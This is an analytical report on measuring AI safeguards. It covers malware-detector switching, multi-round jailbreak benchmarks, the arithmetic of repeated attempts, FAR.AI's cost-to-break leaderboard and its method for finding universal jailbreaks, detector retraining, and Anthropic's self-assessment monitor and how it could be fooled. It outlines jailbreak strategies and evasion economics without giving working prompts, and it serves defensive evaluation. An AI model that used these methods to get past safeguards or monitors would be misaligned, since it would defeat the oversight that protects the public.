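Rashid and Such tried three ways of setting the odds of using each detector. The simplest gives every detector the same chance. Another ranks them, so that with five detectors the best gets a chance of 5 in 15 and the worst 1 in 15. The third treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to the odds first and the attacker responds. This method also counts accuracy for legitimate users, with a weight that depends on how common attacks are. If the defender has no information about the threat, StratDef assumes the strongest attacker and the highest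 share of altered samples.

At that highest level, where every sample is altered malware from the strong attacker, StratDef detected 52.4% on Android and 100% on Windows. A majority vote among the same detectors reached at most 30% on Android. The Windows result was so high partly because attackers could only add features to Windows programs, but could also remove some from Android programs.

Randomness seems to explain only part of this. Single detectors trained on many altered samples also caught over 50% on Android and over 90% on Windows. Selecting detectors with equal probability worked poorly. The game-theoretic version sometimes assigned all the probability to one detector, and against the strong attacker it never used more than 30% of the detectors selected. Choosing good detectors for the expected threat therefore probably mattered more than switching between them.

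Several features of the test favour StratDef. Rashid and Such measured the results with the same simulated attacks they had used to choose the detectors and odds, so they knew how strong the attackers were, which a company wouldn't know. The attackers didn't know which detectors the system contained. Rashid and Such altered lists of program features, with rules meant to keep the malware working, but did not run the altered programs. In a separate test, an attacker who could only send samples and see the answers succeeded up to 19% of the time on Android and less than 1% on Windows.

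Rashid and Such (2023) later tested systems that switch between detectors in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They found that attackers could often evade most of these systems, although StratDef was among the least affected. They also found that some of the systems relied on a single detector in practice.

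## Language-model safeguards: attackers who try again

Companies that offer language models try to stop people from using them to build weapons or break into computers. They train the model to refuse such requests, and many also screen the request, the model's answer or the reasoning it writes before answering. A technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Here a miss is a harmful attempt that gets a harmful answer, and a false alarm is a harmless request that the safeguards block.

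An attacker whose prompt is refused can read the refusal, change the wording and try again within a minute, whereas a fraudster who buys a silicone mask may get only one chance to use it. A language-model safeguard therefore has to withstand repeated attempts, and its miss rate on single attempts can be very misleading.

### Tests with a fixed list of prompts

The simplest test runs a fixed list of harmful prompts, often ones that worked on earlier models, and counts the harmful answers. But developers can collect the same prompts and block them, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well. A low miss rate on an old list may show only that the developer has seen the list and that the safeguard is specialised for those older attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that fixed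 tests had overstated the robustness of most of the published defences they examined.

NIST argues that security tests have to keep changing because real adversaries tailor their methods to particular defences. It sees competitions in which people try to break real models as one way to keep the tests current. Another is to use a language model as the attacker, which is cheaper and easier to repeat.

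### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark for the machine-learning conference ICML, does this with 21 tasks. In each, the defending model does a job, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, that involves handling text the attacker controls. The attacking model sees the defender's earlier replies and can try up to 15 times, while the defender has no memory of previous rounds. A preset check tests whether the defender's output broke the rules of the task, for instance by revealing a password.

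Each of three models served as both attacker and defender. Each pairing had five contests per task, for a total of 315 contests per defender. We calculated the last two columns below from the results for each task.

| Defender | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Within 15 rounds | Highest rate on any task | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% | 60% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% | 87% | 33 points |
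| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 60% | 60 points |

A test of only the first round would have found three successes in 945 contests, hardly enough to tell the models apart. The success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so a longer test would probably have given higher figures. (Jain and colleagues give slightly different results in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) More rounds can also change how models rank, as Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study that compared single-turn and multi-turn tests.

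Here too, the best defender depends on the criterion. Opus has the lowest average, GPT-5.4 has the smallest regret, and Opus and Gemini tie on the worst case. However, the averages for Opus and GPT-5.4 are too close to rank. Each task also had only 15 contests per defender, so a difference like 87% against 60% gives a buyer only weak evidence.

Some of the differences between tasks are real, though. Jain and colleagues repeated a few tasks with 60 contests per defender, using Opus as the attacker. When the task was to keep a password secret, Opus failed 63% of the time, GPT-5.4 23% and Gemini 20%. When it was to judge a scientific paper, Gemini failed 78% of the time, GPT-5.4 2% and Opus never. A company choosing a model for one job should therefore test it on that job.

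A simple defence had equally uneven effects. The researchers added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Across six tasks, this cut the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%. On the paper-judging task, successes fell from 13 in 45 to none, but on the password task they stayed at 18 in 45.

The result also depends on which model attacks and what counts as a success. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, none of the three defenders failed more than 6.7% of the time, while with Opus all failed at least 14% of the time. A broader scoring rule, which counts protected text wherever it appears, even in a refusal, raises the rates to 15.2% for Opus, 10.8% for GPT-5.4 and 22.2% for Gemini, and reverses the order of the top two.

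### The arithmetic of repetition

If a safeguard misses a share *m* of attempts and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a safeguard misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or 37%.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
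|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The top and bottom rows use the lowest and highest rates among 24 models in a public competition in November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The safest model does far better than the weakest against an attacker who tries ten times, but the formula gives both a high chance of failing at least once if the attacker tries 1,000 times.

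### Blocking accounts

The company can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts. If it closes an account at the first flag, an attacker with one account has a 1% chance of success, because a failed first attempt closes the account. The attacker would need 100 accounts for a 63% chance. If the company waits for the third flag, each account gives the attacker about a 3% chance, and 33 accounts are enough to reach 63%.

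Strict blocking can shut out honest users. Suppose the safeguard flags one harmless request in 1,000, and a customer sends 1,000 harmless requests a year. Closing accounts at the first flag would shut out 63% of such customers within a year, while waiting for the third flag would shut out 8%. False alarms also affect some users more than others, so a toxicologist would probably lose an account much sooner than a novelist.

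Blocking also fails if new accounts are free, and it can't stop anyone who has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

A 1% miss rate can mean that every attack has a one-in-100 chance of getting past the detector each time, or that one attack in 100 always gets past and the others never do. Someone who sends the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. Someone who sends 100 different prompts has about a 63% chance in both cases.

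Attackers also learn from their failures. On three of their tasks, Jain and colleagues compared an attacking model that could see its earlier attempts and the replies with one that couldn't. Both had 15 attempts per contest. The model that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the other succeeded in none. This is better evidence of learning than the rise in the success rate from round 1 to round 15, since independent attempts with a 1% chance each would also reach a 14% success rate after 15 rounds.

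When the researchers replayed successful series of inputs against the same model, the inputs worked again in 67% of trials. A safeguard that misses one attempt in 100 may therefore miss most attempts that reuse the first successful inputs, unless the company notices and fixes the gap.

People differ in skill and persistence as well. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, which is a 2.8% success rate and an average of over 1,200 attempts per person. If everyone had made that many attempts, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Many participants probably gave up early, while others were much more skilled. The 2.8% is an average over very different attackers, so it doesn't predict how any one of them will do.

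Defenders can use memory too. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender kept no record of earlier attempts and in 31% when it did. Attackers can get around this by opening a new conversation, unless the safeguard tracks attempts across the whole account.

### Cost to break

Every attempt costs something, because providers charge for queries and a blocked attacker may have to buy a new account. If attempts are independent,

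average cost of the first success = price of an attempt / miss rate.

A safeguard's cost to break is the average amount an attacker spends to get one attempt past it. At a 1% miss rate and five cents an attempt, that is $5, or $505 if each attempt also uses up a $5 account.

A defender who judges safeguards by the cost of breaking them estimates how much attackers might spend, instead of listing the types of attack they might use, and then picks the safeguard that costs more to break. In practice, a tester still has to supply the attacks whose cost is being measured.

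An attacker who spends less than the average cost may still break the safeguard. If *B* is the attacker's budget and *C* is the average cost to break the safeguard, the chance of success is roughly 1 − e^(−*B*/*C*), as long as a single attempt is cheap. An attacker who spends the average cost has a 63% chance, and one who spends a quarter of it has a 22% chance.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published a ranking of four leading models by cost to break. Timm and colleagues describe the method, which in outline has four steps:

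1. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidates. An experienced tester put together 500 more.
2. They tried every candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Candidates that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to a test with 24 more.
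3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain. A candidate that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker can reuse for almost anything in that domain.
4. They divided the money spent on testing a model with random candidates by the number of universal jailbreaks those candidates produced.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert candidates | Average cost to find one at random |
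|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Attacks broke two of the four models for under $300 but did not break the other two. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers confirmed, so the counts may be too low, but the gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be explained by these misses.

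The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to find one that works. The report gives the same bound for both models in every domain, even though its formula depends on each model's price per query, so readers can't use the bound to rank Claude against GPT.

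The lower prices depend heavily on how they are calculated. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time, checks each promising one on about 100 requests for reliability, and gains little from near-duplicates. Excluding biology, the cost per domain was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a quick first check to discard weak candidates, it rose to as much as $954 for Grok 4.5 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked in the same order by cost under every calculation.

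The order of the domains was less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain, at $24, but in the more detailed estimate, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. A developer deciding which domain to fix first should look at both calculations.

Newer versions don't always improve in every domain. The expert's candidates produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other domains. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, though the published results are still those of July. Gray Swan has tested newer models by estimating the chance that a single attempt at chemical misuse succeeds, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures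 can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests.

### What a price leaves out

FAR.AI's price covers the queries but not the time skilled people spent building the toolkit. It also doesn't account for the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random candidates became universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an experienced attacker can break the same safeguard for much less money.

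The price of breaking a model includes the provider's fees, so it can change even if the safeguard doesn't. If a company halved its fees, its model would cost half as much to break. Closing attackers' accounts would raise the true cost, but FAR.AI's formula leaves out this and the risk of arrest.

The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left these for later because they are expensive to run, but noted that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore little evidence of how well either model would resist the kind of attackers Jain and colleagues studied.

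The price of getting an answer doesn't measure the harm the answer can do. A $5,000 jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon could be far worse than a $50 one that produces a clumsy phishing email. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by the capability they give the attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use.

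Cost to break also does not account for false alarms. A model that refused every request would be impossible to break, but useless. Costs to break, like miss rates, should be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

Finally, attackers can choose among models. If two models would be equally helpful to an attacker, the cost of misuse is the cost of breaking the cheaper one. A developer that raises the cost of breaking its own model from $300 to $14,000 protects itself, but may only send the attacker to a competitor.

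### The case for testing known attacks

Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap to run, and anyone with the same prompts can repeat them and compare results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, one of which applies common adversarial techniques. The index also scores how often models answer harmless requests, so a model can't top the ranking by refusing everything. Running a long adaptive attack or a human competition on that many models would cost much more.

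Random attacks take little effort and can also show where a more skilled attacker would succeed. Timm and colleagues compared random and expert attacks across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini. The order of the weak spots was nearly the same for both kinds of attack, with a correlation of 0.93, and the expert mostly had more success against the same weaknesses.

However, a list of prompts built by attacking a single model will usually make other models look safer than they are. Successful attacks that Jain and colleagues recorded against one model worked in 67% of trials against that model but only 12% against the other two. Transfer also depended on direction, with attacks found against GPT-5.4 working on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials and those found against Gemini working on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

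A fixed test is a good first step, as it was for the image detectors, because a safeguard that fails it doesn't need a harder test.

### What real misusers do

How much the harder test matters depends on whether real misusers keep trying or just use a method they found online. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. This doesn't show how misusers usually behave, though.

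Timm and colleagues cite misuse by lone attackers planning shootings and bombings, by a terrorist group, and by states carrying out cyberattacks, though at least one of these cases rests on claims in a lawsuit. They don't say how many tries the attackers needed, whether the attackers used public jailbreaks, or even whether they had to get past a safeguard. Competitions record every attempt, but their participants are there to break models and can win prizes, so they are probably more persistent than the average misuser.

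Even a small share of persistent attackers can determine which safeguard is better. Suppose a company is comparing two safeguards with the same false-alarm rate. Casual attackers try one public prompt and give up, while persistent attackers spend up to $500 each.

| | Casual attackers get through | Average cost to break | Persistent attackers get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tuned to public prompts | 0.5% | $100 | 99% |
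| General safeguard | 2% | $2,000 | 22% |

The tuned safeguard is 1.5 points better against casual attackers and about 77 points worse against persistent ones. By the break-even formula, the general safeguard lets fewer attackers through when more than about 2% of attackers are persistent. Most persistent attackers fail many times before they succeed, so they are flagged repeatedly. The company can therefore roughly estimate their share by counting how many flagged users in its records try again.

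## Language-model safeguards: updating narrow detectors as attacks change

A company that runs a language model can replace its detector for every user overnight, so it could use one that specialises in current attacks and retrain it whenever a new attack appears. New attacks will get through until each update is ready. Whether this works better than a general detector depends on how long the updates take and how much harm attackers do in the meantime.

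Some updating is unavoidable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in a 2025 report that its safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who continuously test the company's safeguards, and says the company used what it learned from each case to strengthen those safeguards.

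### From a new attack to an updated detector

An update takes five steps:

1. **Find the new attack.** The detector missed it, so the company needs another source, such as a user's report, a paid bug hunter or a slower check of answers the model has already given.
2. **Generate variants.** A handful of examples is too few to train on, so a language model writes hundreds more that use the same trick for other harmful requests.
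3. **Retrain the detector** on the examples and variants, mixed with harmless requests.
4. **Check false alarms.** A detector that flags every message in code will stop an attack that uses a cipher, but it will also block people who like puzzles.
5. **Check old attacks.** Training on new material can make a detector worse at what it caught before.

The fourth step can lead to a looser detector. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model with deliberately cautious safeguards, which triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the number of blocks in biology by about 85% two months later. This suggests that getting the false-alarm rate right can take more than one attempt, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can block a new jailbreak.

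### One example of each attack

The approach goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which argued that persistent attackers had broken every defence so far, often within hours of its release, so companies should put more effort into noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took six published jailbreak strategies. One is to write the harmful request in a cipher, and another is to lead up to it over several turns of conversation. The defender saw a few successful examples of each strategy, and a language model generated 1,000 variants per strategy. The researchers then tried new attacks that used the same strategies, and others that used altered versions of them. For the cipher strategy, the defender's examples used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, while the altered version used Morse code.

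The best of five methods retrained a small language model that screens requests. After it was trained on one example of each attack strategy, attacks using those strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Another method, which wrote text-matching rules, was also very effective against the original strategies after one example, but its effectiveness fell much more against the altered versions.

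Across both kinds of attack combined, the success rate was 12% when the detector trained only on repeated copies of the original examples and about 1.3% when it also trained on the variants. Some variants were faulty, though, such as one that was meant to request a bomb and instead requested a household device that gives a warning signal. Training a detector to block requests like that could add false alarms.

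After training, Peng and colleagues reset the detector's threshold to keep the refusal rate steady, and refusals of ordinary chats rose only slightly. But the detector had trained on harmless chats from the same collection as those chats, and the collection's compilers had filtered out inappropriate content. Refusals could rise more among customers who ask about poisons or software flaws for their work.

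A switch to Morse code is also a fairly small change. The study didn't include a seventh strategy the defender had never seen, and its attackers didn't respond to the retrained detector. The 15-fold reduction therefore applies to attackers who modify a method the company already knows, and the miss rate in the first days of a very different attack could be much higher.

### Training against an attacker that improves

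A company can also search for new attacks before criminals use them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector against an automated attacker that keeps a pool of methods for disguising a request. The attacker expands the pool by collecting methods from public sources, combining and altering the ones it has, and revising those that fail. In each round, it looks for disguises that fool the current detector, and the detector then trains on them. The pool eventually held 200 methods.

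The attacker also disguises harmless requests, so that the detector can't just learn to treat any odd format as an attack. When Qi and colleagues left out this step, the detector caught more harmful requests but let through only 81.5% of a set of everyday practical questions, down from 98.8%. A company that looked only at the miss rate would have chosen this version, because the miss rate doesn't count harmless requests that are blocked.

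On nine public sets of harmful prompts, the finished detector caught 95.0% on average, compared with 89.0% for the best rival, YuFeng-XGuard. Its lowest catch rate on any set was 87.6%, the highest minimum of any detector, compared with 75.5% for YuFeng. It was never more than 2 points behind the best detector on a set, and that largest gap was on the only set where YuFeng did better. It passed nearly all the harmless requests in six ordinary sets, but blocked 20% of those in a set meant to provoke unnecessary refusals, compared with 41% for YuFeng.

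The detector had probably trained on many of the methods in these tests, since the prompt sets were public and the attacker collected methods from public platforms. A better test of unseen attacks left whole families of attack out of training. Those attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the training pool held 50 methods and 26% when it held 200. They still succeeded 49% of the time against a detector trained only on a fixed pool of 50. Training on a wide range of attacks evidently helps against unfamiliar ones, but about a quarter of them still got through.

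Qi and colleagues also tested detectors from each stage against attackers from every stage. Later detectors resisted earlier attackers better, so retraining had not weakened their defenses against old attacks. But an attacker with 150 methods succeeded 84% of the time against the detector from the 50-method stage. A detector can quickly lose effectiveness if attackers keep developing new methods after its training stops.

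### Collecting attacks from papers and mistakes

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) updates a detector without retraining a model. It keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and examples of harmful answers. It searches the internet for new material and compares each request with the library. If a request passes but a second check finds the model's answer harmful, the system adds the request to the library.

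The tests used over 1,400 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. When protecting one of three models, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of the jailbreaks, while the best rival, Llama Guard 4, caught 72.0%. GuardrailAgent also flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, so part of its lead may come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts.

GuardrailAgent was less reliable against attacks whose prompts vary more. It caught every prompt from several attacks that reuse a fixed template, but only 70% to 91% of those from TAP and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, making it look less like those in the library.

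The 93.9% is weak evidence about new attacks because Chang and colleagues filled the library from widely used jailbreak datasets before the test, which included well-known public jailbreaks. In a more informative experiment, they started with an empty library and let the system learn only from its own mistakes. Its detection rate on incoming requests rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. But the later prompts used the same attack strategies as the earlier ones, so the experiment measures how quickly the system learns to detect an attack after first encountering it.

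Retraining also requires the company to find out which attacks got through. In a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the check on incoming requests missed 13.7%, and the check on answers caught only 15.9% of those misses. The rest would not have been available for retraining, so a better retraining method would not solve this problem.

### A general detector that looks for new misuse

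One way to find such attacks is to run a general detector in the background. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method called self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation it has just had. The system adds a short instruction after each answer, and Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*).

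This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the increase at under 2%, whereas a separate model that rereads everything can use almost a quarter of the system's computing power.

The same report describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment. Claude still recognised both kinds of misuse almost as well as before. This is good evidence that the method can extend to kinds of harm it wasn't trained to flag, though Claude had no doubt read about fraud and hacking in its earlier general training. It is weaker evidence about new jailbreaks, because these are new ways of asking and may involve a familiar kind of harm.

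Larger models were much better at detecting misuse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of misuse and the largest caught 96%, according to 凤凰网. This fits the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is a capability and that more powerful models should notice subtler cases.

Self-assessment works less well as a live filter, where it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each refusal. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no feedback from it.

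Reviewers can't read every flag, since misuse is rare and most flags would be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate. Anthropic's system groups flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to the company's safety staff. It once found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one customer. Someone who makes only one dangerous request would be much harder to find.

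Zhang and colleagues say that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. A general detector can do this even if it is too slow or too easily evaded to block requests. It flags a suspicious group of conversations, staff confirm what is happening, and the company uses the confirmed cases to generate variants and retrain a narrow detector.

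The same trick could fool both the model and its self-assessment. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model, though less capable, is isolated from whatever led the main model to cooperate. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't bypass. Finding misuse that other tools missed is a point in favour of self-assessment, but it doesn't answer this objection, because nobody can count the attacks that fooled every tool.

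### Why agreement is not a miss rate

At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier makes mistakes too, so the share of misuse that self-assessment misses may differ from 22%.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them, plus 200 harmless ones by mistake. Self-assessment agrees with 780 of those 1,000 flags. Its true miss rate could still be almost anything within a wide range:

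| | Harmful conversations caught, out of the classifier's 800 | Caught among the 200 the classifier missed | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 780 | 200 | 2% |
| Worst case | 580 | 0 | 42% |

In the best case, the classifier caught the 20 harmful conversations that self-assessment misses. If the tester took the classifier's verdict as the truth, the 200 that only self-assessment catches would count as false alarms. Scoring a detector this way penalises it for finding new misuse, which is the main reason to run it.

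The worst case is less likely, because self-assessment would have to repeat every one of the classifier's false alarms. Shared blind spots are a more realistic concern. Anthropic trained self-assessment on verdicts from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so self-assessment will probably miss kinds of misuse that Mythos doesn't detect. To estimate the true miss rate, people would have to check a random sample of conversations, including ones that neither system flagged. Because misuse is rare, the sample would have to be very large, or the testers would have to add their own attacks.

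### How fast updates have to be

Suppose a specialised detector misses 2% of current attacks and 60% of new ones, while a general detector with the same false-alarm rate misses 15% of both. All attackers switch to a new method every 60 days, and the company takes *u* days to update the specialised detector, counting from the first use of the new method. Attacks arrive at a steady rate, so

specialised detector's average miss rate = 2% + 58% × *u*/60.

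| Days to update | Specialised detector's average miss rate | General detector's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 15% |
| 7 | 8.8% | 15% |
| 13.4 | 15% | 15% |
| 30 | 31% | 15% |
| 60 | 60% | 15% |

The specialised detector is better only if updates take less than about 13 days, including the time it takes to notice the attack. This limit comes from the break-even formula, under which new attacks can make up at most 13/58, or 22%, of the total. A company that retrains its detector in a day but needs two weeks to notice a new attack would do better with the general one.

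The limit depends on the assumptions. If the detector still misses 10% of the new attacks after each update, the limit is 6 days. If attackers share a working method and send three times as many attacks while it works, the limit is about 5 days.

Attackers may also switch methods because of the update. Suppose they keep using a method until the company blocks it, then need *s* days to find another. The specialised detector is better if updates take less than about 0.29 × *s* days. That limit is 17 days if attackers need 60 days, 2 days if they need a week, and about 7 hours if they need a day. Automated attackers could make the shorter times realistic. DARWIN's attacker, which already had its pool of methods, needed fewer than four queries on average to get a harmful request past YuFeng-XGuard.

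### Harm that an update can't undo

When miss rates are averaged, seven good weeks can offset one bad one. Averaging is reasonable for spam or small scams, where a company can tolerate some losses while it prepares an update. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may not be enough by itself if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

Suppose there are ten ordinary attacks a day and updates take 7 days. Over a 60-day cycle, the specialised detector lets through 42 attacks before the update and about 11 afterwards, or about 53 in total, while the general detector lets through 90. Suppose also that one attacker per cycle wants help with a biological weapon and has a jailbreak that nobody has used before. This attacker has a 60% chance of getting past the specialised detector and a 15% chance of getting past the general one. The specialised detector still stops about 37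 more ordinary attacks, but the general detector is the better choice if the weapon attack would do more than about 83 times as much harm as an ordinary one (37.4 / 0.45), and an attack that started an epidemic would do far more harm than that.

The result depends on when the dangerous attacker arrives. Someone who came on a random day and used the same methods as everyone else would have an 8.8% chance of getting past the specialised detector, so that detector would still be the better choice. But an attacker with a new jailbreak has good reason to save it for the request that matters most. If the jailbreak is first used on that request, even an update an hour later is too late. Fast updates help if the attacker needs weeks of assistance, because the company may be able to cut off the rest.

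The general detector isn't enough by itself in such cases either. The company would also need to limit attempts, since an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

A company could use narrow, quickly updated detectors for scams and a broader, stricter one for weapons. Stricter screening causes more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger hacking abilities, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests while the company works on their robustness and false-alarm rate.
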